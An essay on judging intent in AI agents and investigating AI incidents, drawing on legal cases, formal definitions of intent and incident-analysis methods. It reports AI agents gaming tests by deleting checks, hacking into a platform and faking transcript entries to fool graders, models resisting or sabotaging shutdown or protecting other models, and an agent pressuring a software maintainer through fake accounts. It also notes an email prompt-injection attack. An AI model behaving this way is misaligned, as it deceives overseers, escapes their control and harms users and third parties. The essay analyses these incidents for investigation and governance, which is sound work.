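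Combining what several people know does not create a shared purpose. If a bank teller wants to please a customer and a compliance officer wants to go home early, their aims do not add up to a plan to hide cash from the government. Likewise, when an AI system splits a job among several agents, its logs might together contain every fact needed to foresee a harm that no agent was trying to cause.

### What a program shows about its owner

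In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide what B2C2, a trading company, knew about contracts that its computer had made overnight. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 it changed some passwords and accidentally cut off its own pricing program from outside markets. As orders on the exchange ran out, Quoine's software calculated that two customers might be unable to repay their loans and began buying ether on their behalf at the best price available. It bought from B2C2, whose software was offering ether at about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the 13 trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

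Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the buyers had made a mistake and B2C2 knew it. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. The majority therefore examined what Maxime Boonen, the director who had written most of the software, knew from when he programmed it until the trades. They asked whether he had known, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken buyer would accept that price, and had set out to exploit the mistake. They found that he had not. He had included the price mainly to keep the software running when it had too few orders to calculate from, and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened.

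Jonathan Mance, who dissented, thought it artificial to judge a contract by what a programmer had foreseen the year before. He asked what any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. He found the answer obvious, because B2C2 had emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown".

In the American case against Michael Coscia, a commodities trader, a program's design helped prove its owner's intent. Prosecutors accused him of spoofing, or placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone can accept it. His programs placed a small order that he wanted filled, then large orders on the other side of the market to push the price towards it. Each round took about two-thirds of a second, and he made $1.4 million in about ten weeks.

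The Seventh Circuit's *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017) describes the evidence of Coscia's intent. His programs cancelled the large orders after a set time, when someone began to fill them, or once the small order had gone through. The programs' designer testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy". On one exchange, traders filled about 52% of his small orders and 0.5% of his large ones. When investigators asked why only the large orders had these safeguards, he replied, "That's just how it was programmed."

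The judges upheld his conviction, holding that the cancellation rules "clearly indicate an intent to cancel", as quoted by LexBlog. They distinguished spoofing from lawful orders that a trader cancels only if some condition fails, according to The Hedge Fund Journal's *Spoofing Conviction Upheld*.

Both programs followed rules that a person had chosen and could be asked about. The Singapore judges stressed that B2C2's software was deterministic: the same input always produced the same output. The trial judge had expected the law to develop for AI with "a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* considers whose state of mind should count when the software is less predictable. The engineers who train a language model don't write the rules it follows, so their knowledge may reveal little about why it deleted a database.

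The legal scholar Shruti Rajagopalan, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), argues that the law has treated corporations, Hindu idols and even rivers as legal persons for two thousand years. But these have always acted through human officeholders whom authorities could question, prosecute and replace. AI agents, by contrast, act without legal personhood, and sometimes without an identifiable human who is responsible.

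### Defining intent by what would have changed

In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) start from the idea that, roughly, a person intends an outcome of an act if he would not have done it had it made no difference to that outcome. Their full definition needs a model of what causes what, the agent's beliefs expressed as probabilities, and numbers for how much the agent values each outcome.

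Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, build on this. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he would not have started the fire if the money were coming anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still have started the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

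Both definitions share one test: an agent intended an outcome if it would have acted differently had that outcome been certain anyway. More formally, the agent intended the outcome if

value of what it did ≤ value of the best alternative, with the outcome certain

Ward and colleagues point out that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intent can count an outcome as intended even if the agent cannot influence it. For example, a video app might do best if its user falls asleep with the app running, but the app cannot make that happen, so Ward and colleagues' definition does not count it as intended.

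Under the test, Bob also does not count as intending what happened to the car, even though he knew it would happen. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) seeks definitions that judges can use without depending on how the AI works. These must include oblique intent, so that a man who bombs an aircraft for the insurance money also counts as intending the passengers' deaths. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) adds oblique intent to two existing formal accounts, because under a narrow definition unacceptable harm can be dismissed as a side effect.

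### An agent that deletes a failing test

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a payment program and make its tests pass. One test, which checks that the program rejects negative amounts, fails. The agent deletes that test, and the test report then shows every remaining test passing.

| Outcome that was certain anyway | If the agent would then leave the test alone | If it would still delete the test |
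|---|---|---|
| A passing report | It deleted the test to get the report | It may have had another reason, such as believing the test was out of date |
| The developer believes the program works | It deleted the test to mislead the developer | Misleading the developer was probably a side effect |
| Customers receive the faulty program | It deleted the test to get the fault released, which would be sabotage | Releasing the fault was probably not its aim |

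An agent whose training rewarded passing tests would probably leave the test alone in the first case and delete it in the other two. It would have intended the passing report but not the harm to customers. The developer wanted a passing report too, but only as a sign that the program worked. If the agent knew the fault would reach customers, it could still count as having obliquely intended that under Ashton's approach.

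An agent that would delete a test even if a passing report were guaranteed may still have intended to get the report, because it may have two reasons that are each sufficient. Suppose the agent values a passing report at 5 and a faster test run at 5, and deleting the test carries a penalty of 1. Deleting the test is then worth 9 and leaving it alone is worth 0. If the report is guaranteed either way, leaving the test alone is worth 5, so the agent still deletes it. The same happens if only the faster run is guaranteed. If both are guaranteed, leaving the test alone is worth 10 and the agent does so. Both definitions therefore use the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would change the agent's choice, and they count every outcome in that set as intended.

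The answer also depends on how the investigator divides up events. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner illustrate this with a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop. Whoever pulls the lever intends only to hit the man if the model separates the collision from his death, but intends his death if the model treats them as one event. Similarly, an investigator who treats "the test is gone" and "customers are unprotected" as one event will find that the agent intended to leave customers unprotected.

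Nobody can look up what a passing report is worth to a language model, so Ward and colleagues also propose a version based on behaviour. The investigator guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent then acts differently. Ward and colleagues apply this test to a program that had learned to play a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the program, it still went to the end, so getting the coin had not been its aim.

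With language models, it is hard to change only one thing. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. If applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach him by translating them. Ward and colleagues think the extra sentence may instead have revealed what the text was about, or made GPT-4 give more weight to avoiding harm. Telling the coding agent that the report will show a pass whatever happens could similarly alert it that somebody is paying attention to the tests.

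### Judging conduct instead

Ayres and Balkin (2024) would avoid most of these difficulties. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, they argue that current AI agents do not have intentions as humans do, and that if liability depends on intention, people could escape it by using AI. They would hold the people who design, deploy and use the system to objective standards, which judge conduct against an outside measure such as reasonable care. A court would then ask whether a reasonable company would have let an agent delete tests without review, and the agent's reasons would not matter.

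Mance's test in the Quoine case was objective in this sense, and it would have reversed the result. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intent by the agent's own beliefs, but even they allow blame to depend on the beliefs the agent should have had. In their example, a doctor is too lazy to read a warning about a drug and honestly thinks the drug is safe for a patient with a heart condition, but that belief should not protect him from blame.

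The proposal works less well for wrongs that the law defines by intent. Honest traders cancel orders too, so a ban on cancelling would punish them along with the spoofers. A court could instead presume intent from a pattern like Coscia's, but it would still be judging intent, using conduct as the evidence.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, defend that kind of attribution. They cite experiments in which AI agents persisted with goals and formed strategies, and propose a list of factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. They would not make the AI a legal person. According to a summary by the law firm Jones Walker, attribution "can operate without status", and responsibility would fall on people or institutions such as the developer. They agree with Ayres and Balkin about who should be held responsible, but disagree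 about whether a court may describe the machine's conduct as intentional.

Designers may need a definition of machine intent even if courts do not. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should build agents that obey human laws. An agent that obeys the law against spoofing needs some way to tell a decoy order from one it is willing to have filled. Engineers also cannot use a standard of reasonable care to decide whether to fix a faulty agent by clarifying its instructions or changing its training.

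### The lesson of the chimpanzees

In the 1970s several teams tried to teach apes human language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, whose team had taught signs to a chimpanzee called Nim, studied video recordings and concluded in 1979 that Nim had largely been imitating his teachers. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, compares the ape studies with research on scheming, in which AI systems covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers did not want. It warns against three faults of the ape studies: attributing too many human traits to other agents, relying on anecdotes, and lacking a strong theory.

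The comparison with Nim's teachers raises a problem for some demonstrations of machine intent. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, and it stopped hinting if the user had already said the word. GPT-4 passes the test for intent, but the goal came from the researchers' instruction, so the result is no evidence that a model would form such a goal by itself.

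A formal definition partly answers the complaint about theory. Ward and colleagues offer theirs as a way to use words like "intends" without assuming human psychology, and it gives predictions that can be tested. If the coding agent deleted the test for the sake of the report, the definition implies that it will stop deleting the test once the report no longer depends on it. But the definition also covers very simple devices. A thermostat would not heat a room that was going to be warm anyway, so it arguably intends the room to be warm. Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural version covers a very broad range of systems, and consider it more appropriate the more closely a system resembles a rational agent. Intent in this minimal sense may help an engineer predict what an agent will do next, but it is a poor basis for calling the agent guilty.

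Anecdotes also have some use. One well-documented case can show that a model is capable of deleting a test and concealing it, which is enough reason to add a safeguard. It cannot show how often this happens or why, and a vivid explanation such as the Replit agent's "panic" can make people stop looking for the cause. The warning against attributing human traits to models also applies to innocent explanations, since "it got confused" is a claim about a state of mind too.

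## Investigating an AI failure

Anyone who wants to apply a definition of machine intent to a real incident needs evidence of what the agent was told, what it did and what it would have done in other circumstances. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list what investigators should collect. They adapt methods from aviation and other industries that trace accidents back through a chain of causes, and they look for causes in three places:

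- the system, including the model's training and its scaffolding, the software that passes text and commands between the model and its tools
- the context, such as a vague request, a broken tool or a web page containing hostile instructions
- "cognitive errors", in which the agent overlooks something, misunderstands it, chooses badly or carries out a good choice badly

They use "cognitive" for flaws that show in an agent's behaviour, without assuming that it has a humanlike mind.

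In 2025 security researchers reported that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal private data. Public accounts don't establish whether the assistant mistook the hidden text for its user's request or identified it as malicious and obeyed anyway. The first would be a mistake in James Reason's sense, and the second would be closer to a violation. An outsider cannot tell which it was without the logs and the model's written reasoning.

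An investigation can follow seven steps, each with a counterpart in an older profession.

| Step | Human practice | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the logs and the exact model version | Securing a crashed aircraft's recorders | Complete inputs and outputs, version, settings |
| Build a timeline | Crash investigation | A time for each action |
| Rule out ordinary faults | The NTSB's tests of the 767's elevators | Tool errors, time limits, recent software changes |
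| Replay with one condition changed | Simulator flights and laboratory re-creations | The same model, instructions and tools |
| Compare rates | Statistical review of hospital deaths | Counts from many runs, including uneventful ones |
| Examine the model's internals | Laboratory examination of wreckage | Access to the numbers inside the model |
| Check its account against the log | Cross-examination | A record that the agent could not alter |

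### Preserving the evidence

An agent's log should contain everything that went into the model and came out of it, including the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, web pages and tool results, written reasoning and commands. Ezell and colleagues want separate logs for each part of the scaffolding, since an agent may fail to fix a bug only because the scaffolding never showed it the full error message. They also want logs to record the random seed and temperature, which affect the randomness in the model's choice of words, and each tool's state before, during and after the incident.

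These records are often kept only briefly. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also had agreements with some approved customers to normally store nothing. An investigation that opened six weeks after an incident might therefore find no log. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for an initial period, extending that period when an incident needs investigating, and keeping logs longer where agents do risky work such as handling money.

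The model itself is also evidence. In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident. They describe their work in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 95% of the agents involved were running an internal research model, which OpenAI deactivated, encrypted and restricted after the incident. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant that the investigators could not run the model and nobody could replay the incident with it.

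### Timelines and ordinary faults

The transcripts in the Hugging Face case gave only approximate start and end times for each agent. The investigators worked out times for individual actions and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Their timeline shows that on 8 July, agents meant to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages. Roughly 1,200 agents eventually took part, and about 700 of them joined the attack, which accelerated on 11 July.

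The timeline also led back to an ordinary fault in the test the agents were taking, which measured their ability to exploit software flaws. Its designers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible to complete in the intended way, and the agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. This helps explain why so many agents had a reason to cheat at the same time, though it doesn't make the break-in an accident.

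In other cases an ordinary fault explains nearly everything. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, investigated why OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored below the older GPT-5 Codex on a test of command-line tasks. In Transluce's own runs, the gap was 11.4 percentage points. Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) reports that the newer model ran out of time in 49% of its runs, against 29% for the older one, and that the test's instructions never mentioned a time limit. On tasks where neither ran out of time, the newer model did better by 7 points. That comparison may favor the newer model because it excludes the kind of work it was slowest at, but the time limit is still a much better explanation for the gap than deliberate underperformance.

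Investigators can organise the possible faults in a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from the failure to the combinations of events that could have produced it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites work in which language models suggested possible causes from incident reports. A longer list of causes helps, but it may still be incomplete. The Navy's investigators in the Iowa case went wrong by trusting that their list was complete.

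### Replay and rates

Most language models choose their words partly at random, so a single replay shows little. An investigator has to run the agent many times from the recorded starting point, count how often it repeats the act, and then do the same with one condition changed.

Suppose the coding agent that deleted a failing test does so again in 30 of 100 unchanged replays, but in only 1 of 100 when a passing report is guaranteed. The true rate for the unchanged runs could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 39%, but chance could not plausibly explain a drop to 1%. Getting a passing report was probably the reason for most of the deletions. If the rate stayed near 30%, the investigator would look for another reason.

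Replay works less well for rare events. An agent that deletes a database once in 100,000 runs has about a 1% chance of doing it at least once in 1,000 replays. Replay is also less reliable if the agent used a website that has since changed, which is one reason to record the state of its tools.

The number of incidents is a poor guide to how often AI agents misbehave without the number of uneventful runs. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* sorts its evidence about agents into the detective's categories of means, motive and opportunity. It documents 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These are enough to show that this happens at several companies. To compare one company's agents with another's, an investigator would also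 need to know how many tasks each had done and how hard each company had looked for incidents. The same kind of information is needed in the cases of nurses whose patients died.

### Internals and the agent's own account

Researchers can record the numbers that a model computes as it reads a text and look for patterns that appear when, for example, it makes a false statement or recognises a test. They can then suppress a pattern and replay the episode to see whether the behaviour changes. Like a metallurgist's report on a broken bolt, this evidence does not depend on the model's own account. But a pattern that accompanied lying in one set of examples may mean something else in another. Outsiders also need the developer's permission to examine the internals of a closed model, and Ezell and colleagues recommend secure access programmes for serious incidents.

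The cause may also lie in training. After the Hugging Face incident, METR proposed that outside investigators be able to search a model's training data for similar behaviour, to learn how often it had occurred. The most thorough test would be to remove part of the training data and see how the resulting model behaves. According to The Decoder, METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

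The last step is to compare what the agent wrote about its actions with an independent record of them. The Replit agent's messages about its "panic" show why text written after the event needs checking. Reasoning written before the act is better evidence, but it too can misrepresent what led to the act. In the Hugging Face case the logs were also suspect, because the agents had researched how to alter their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries. All the fakes that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests of the technique. They checked the transcripts by tracing messages from the shared board back to the agents that had written them.

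The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also powered about 5% of the attacking agents. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one summary, it did not make clear that an agent's conduct had been plainly malicious and deceptive. The investigators found no sign that the model was lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it were.

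The investigators' findings are still fairly informative about intent. The agents' reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned task and joined anyway. They seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer. They wanted to doctor their transcripts because they expected a grader to read them and disqualify cheats, but the investigators understood that OpenAI was running no such check. The conduct was therefore deliberate, although part of the plan rested on a false belief. In a Techdirt article on these incidents, the technology writer Glyn Moody calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism (Moody, 2026). Investigators can avoid the word by reporting what the agents did, what they apparently knew and what changed their behaviour.

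### The shutdown dispute

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that some models interfered with their own shutdown. It gave each model a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, the model learned that asking for the next problem would trigger a script that shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it sabotaged the shutdown and kept working. OpenAI's o3 did this often, sometimes even after being explicitly told to allow the shutdown.

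Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions were the cause, because they told the model both to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would stop it from finishing. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes how the researchers rebuilt the test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of five conditions.

| What the model was told | Runs in which it complied at once |
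|---|---|
| The next request will cause a shutdown | 7% |
| The same, with an earlier warning to comply | 84% |
| Complying takes priority over the problems | 100% |
| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shut down after submitting the answers | 100% |

They also tried the last three conditions on o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, with 500 runs each, and both always complied.

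Gemini complied in 7% of runs, but the other 93% may include runs without sabotage, because the team counted any action other than asking for the next problem as a failure, even a harmless one such as handing in the answers early. When Gemini failed to comply despite the warning, its written reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or saving its work. In 89% of those runs, it also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle.

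The last row of the table is the best evidence against a wish to survive. A model that valued its own survival would have as much reason to resist after the problems as during them. If it resisted in even 1% of runs, the chance of seeing no resistance in 1,000 runs would be about 0.004%. But a weaker preference that always gives way to clear instructions would not show up in these runs, and the team accepted that its results don't rule one out.

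Palisade's *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* describes tests of increasingly firm prompts, the last of which stated that allowing shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Clearer wording reduced resistance, but OpenAI's reasoning models often still resisted. The resistance rate of xAI's Grok 4 rose from 93% to 97% under stricter wording, according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*.

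Google DeepMind's team also ran Palisade's clarified prompts in its own version of the test, and they were again less effective than the team's own prompt. One reason may be that the team's prompt made two changes at once. It gave shutdown priority, and it told the model to keep asking for the next problem, because Gemini had sometimes tried to comply by doing nothing. Rerunning the test with only one of these changes would show which mattered. It is also hard to call Palisade's final prompt ambiguous in the ordinary sense. The two sets of results show that the models are very sensitive to wording, but not necessarily that they misunderstood the instructions.

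Readers of the Google DeepMind post disagreed about what the sensitivity means. One argued that the models understood that staying on would help them reach their goal, and merely gave more weight to an explicit order when they received one. That would be worrying, because staying on helps with almost any goal, and developers cannot write an order against every harmful shortcut. Another replied that a model may avoid shutdown to finish its current task without having any general tendency to preserve itself. The replays cannot settle this, because both sides predict that the model will resist shutdown when the task is unfinished and comply when it is done.

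Palisade's fuller study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), covers thirteen models and more than 100,000 runs. It confirms that wording matters. Oddly, models were less likely to obey the shutdown instruction when it was in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a philosophical reassessment, argues that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also argues that the claim that future models would resist shutdown where the result would be catastrophic needs much more evidence than the claim that some current models resist in some situations.

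A related 2026 experiment tested whether models would protect other models from shutdown. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to do this. Another Google DeepMind team had found that scheming almost vanished when prompts did not stress the importance of the goal. Dawn Song, who worked on the new experiment, told Fortune that its prompts contained no such language. That rules out the innocent explanation that the prompts' emphasis on the goal caused the behavior, though other innocent explanations may remain.

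The table sets the main claims against the legal standards of proof.

| Claim | Main evidence | Standard met |
|---|---|---|
| Some models interfered with shutdown in this test | Over 100,000 runs, and a second team saw the same behaviour | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| Wording strongly affects how often they do it | Both teams' comparisons | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro was trying to finish or save its work | Its written reasoning, and full compliance once the task was over | Clear and convincing |
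| Conflicting instructions explain o3's resistance | It complied with Google DeepMind's wording but not always with Palisade's | Preponderance, narrowly |
| Conflicting instructions explain Grok 4's resistance | Resistance rose under stricter wording | Not proved |
| Any of the models valued its own survival | No result requires this explanation | Not proved |

A developer can act without proof of the last claim. An agent that disables an off switch to finish its arithmetic problems is a hazard whatever its underlying reason, and putting the switch beyond its reach is an easy precaution.

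### Outside investigators

Developers hold nearly all the evidence, so outsiders investigate on terms developers allow. OpenAI invited Wijk and colleagues for two days, then asked them back twice, sharing more data each time. They took no payment apart from roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. The two sides agreed on seven questions, which left out whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour and whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information, although the investigators could usually describe what was missing.

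In October 2026 Anthropic went further by giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They first studied how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers.

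Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their METR review under earlier terms, but redacted nothing. However, they had seen only an internal report, while the embedded team saw much more information that a competitor would want. Deeper access may therefore lead to better-supported conclusions that the public is less able to check.

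OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four organisations: METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers. Apollo is sending six people for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in detail:

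- The pilot lasts six weeks, and OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access.
- Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.
- OpenAI can ask for redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can say if they mattered.
- Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the unredacted report.

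The ban on publishing about internal models is the most serious limit. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was internal, so under these terms Transluce could not have told the public what it found.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-level access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes researchers who complain that the programme falls far short. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but welcomes the choice of organisations and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to set up the programme.

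An investigator's independence also depends on its funding. Transluce takes no revenue from AI companies, but according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its 2025 revenue came from donations by Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees. Publishing these figures lets readers take the conflict of interest into account, but doesn't remove it.

### Reporting laws and an accident board

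The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the authorities. A 2025 draft of the accompanying code of practice asked for the chain of events and an analysis of the root cause, but Ezell and colleagues noted that the EU had not explained how to do the analysis. For high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, the Act also requires providers to tell the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect a later inquiry. The EU has postponed the Act's duties for these systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

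California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Reportable incidents include a model using deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer has to decide whether the model's conduct was deceptive before it knows whether it must report, and a company that would rather not report can call the same conduct a malfunction.

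None of these laws creates an investigator with powers like the NTSB's. The American computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board in 2016. The closest the United States has come is the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and company executives that began studying major computer intrusions in 2022. It could not compel anyone to give evidence, and the government dismissed its members in January 2025.

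The Hugging Face investigation revived the idea of an investigation board for AI. A LessWrong comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called for investigators to have access and editorial independence like the NTSB's and, if companies refuse, for a law requiring both for incidents above a set severity. Chris Painter, METR's president, told a Senate subcommittee that policymakers need reliable facts about what people have observed AI systems do (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). A board could supply those facts without a developer's permission.

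### No-blame inquiry or liability

Air-safety boards do not apportion blame, partly so that people will talk to them. Fear of blame also gives AI companies a reason to stay silent, and this affects investigators who need a company's invitation. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew they might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders, and that this influenced their judgment when drafting and redacting, though they stand by their conclusions. A board that could demand evidence would not have to be so careful, because it would not depend on invitations.

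The case for liability is that someone has to pay for the damage, and that companies take more care when they might have to pay. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, write that OpenAI missed several chances to spot its agents' activity, the first in late May. A court could ask whether a reasonable company would have noticed the activity, regardless of what the agents intended, while a no-blame board would ask only how to notice it sooner.

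American courts can admit a safety board's factual findings as evidence, but not its conclusions. The same rule would suit AI, provided the board could compel evidence. Aviation offers some protection from blame in return for openness. An AI company that chooses its investigators, sets their questions and redacts their report already has much of that protection without having to be as open.

Liability could also encourage companies to keep fewer logs. The American rule on lost data, Rule 37(e), would do little to stop this, because a company that deletes all its logs after 30 days, before anyone has thought of suing, is not deleting them to keep them out of court. Legislators who want logs kept long enough for a board or a court to read them will have to set the retention period themselves.

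## Where the comparison with human actors breaks down

Even complete logs need interpreting. Crash investigators, judges and auditors interpret conduct using assumptions about people, most of which they never have to state. Six of these assumptions matter for judging intent, and some hold much better than others for AI systems.

| Assumption about people | Example | For an AI system |
|---|---|---|
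| One continuous person did the act | Lubitz's altitude settings on the earlier flight | Fails for a single run, survives for a model version |
| Stress and surprise show | The Atlas Air first officer's "whoa" | Fails for tone, survives for what the agent does next |
| Life history reveals motive | The search for a motive in Hartwig's life | Works better with the training records, fails without them |
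| Hiding something shows awareness of wrongdoing | The question about clearing logs in the Akhter case | Fails for silence, survives for elaborate deception |
| The actor's own account is informative | RaDonda Vaught's admission | Survives in part: an admission counts for much more than silence |
| Nobody can rerun the event | The loss of the Popi M | False, which favours the investigator |

### One continuous actor

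The altitude settings on Lubitz's first flight that morning were persuasive evidence of intent because the same man, who could remember what he had tried, flew the aircraft back about two hours later. Two runs of an AI agent start from the same model, but nothing from one run reaches the next unless somebody gives the agent a memory or a shared file.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had to deal with this in July 2026. It had set several models a hacking challenge with access to the real internet and some safety filters switched off. In the worst run, according to AISI (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt did no real harm. AISI's *Incident Report* says that an agent took unsanctioned action against real people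 or organisations in ten of 122 runs. Nine of those were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which leaves one in the other models' 79 runs.

Whether Mythos 5 attacks strangers has no yes-or-no answer. It took unsanctioned action in 21% of its runs at one task, and with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. An investigator who had read only one of the other 34 transcripts would have seen no such action. Investigators should therefore study the model version in a particular set-up and treat each run as a sample of its behaviour. In one respect this evidence is better than the evidence about people, because one bad run is evidence about every copy of the model, whereas an airline learns little about its other pilots from one pilot's suicide.

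People are less constant than the assumption suggests, too. A nurse at the end of a night shift may act unlike herself, but the law still treats her as one actor because somebody has to answer for the act. Neither a run nor a model version can pay damages. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues argue in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (2026) that inquiries into the Hugging Face attack risk making OpenAI's defence for it if they focus on the model's behaviour and neglect the design environment and management's decisions. That is a good reason for a court to look beyond the model, though the engineers who have to repair it still need to know how it tends to behave.

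### Stress and surprise

In the crash cases, investigators could listen for raised pitch, exclamations and silence. An AI agent has no voice. Alarmed words in its text are a poor substitute, because the model learned from human writing, in which people who have just destroyed something often say they panicked.

There may be something closer to a stress signal inside the model. In some experiments, researchers add a pattern representing a concept to the numbers a model is computing, then ask whether it notices any interference. Some models do, and earlier researchers took this as a sign that models can monitor their own internal states. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added a condition that pushed the model towards the concept through the wording of the prompt alone. Four models often reported interference there as well, even when told to distinguish the two cases.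 They seemed to detect that something was unusual without being able to tell what, just as a rise in a pilot's pitch can indicate stress without revealing its cause. The models were also answering a direct question, so the experiment does not show that a working agent would mention its surprise unprompted.

In the crash cases, however, tone was less useful evidence than what a pilot did on discovering the truth. An agent's log usually contains the equivalent evidence, because it records both the message that revealed the problem and the agent's next command. When Claude Code deleted about 48,000 of a developer's working files by mistake, its first message afterwards told him to stop and read. An agent that learned of the same mistake and went on deleting would be much harder to excuse. Training can teach a model to report its errors politely, so quickly admitting an error is weaker evidence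 of innocence than quickly stopping.

### Life history

A psychological autopsy depends on the memories of relatives and friends who already know how the person died. A model has no debts or divorce to investigate, but its developer may have a record, made at the time, of what shaped it. For example, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed that the company had exposed models' written reasoning to grading pressure and had trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Developers can also retrain a model without the suspicious episode, whereas nobody can rerun Hartwig's life without the quarrel with his friend.

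Only those who hold the records have this advantage. Outsiders depend on what the company discloses, which for most models is very little.

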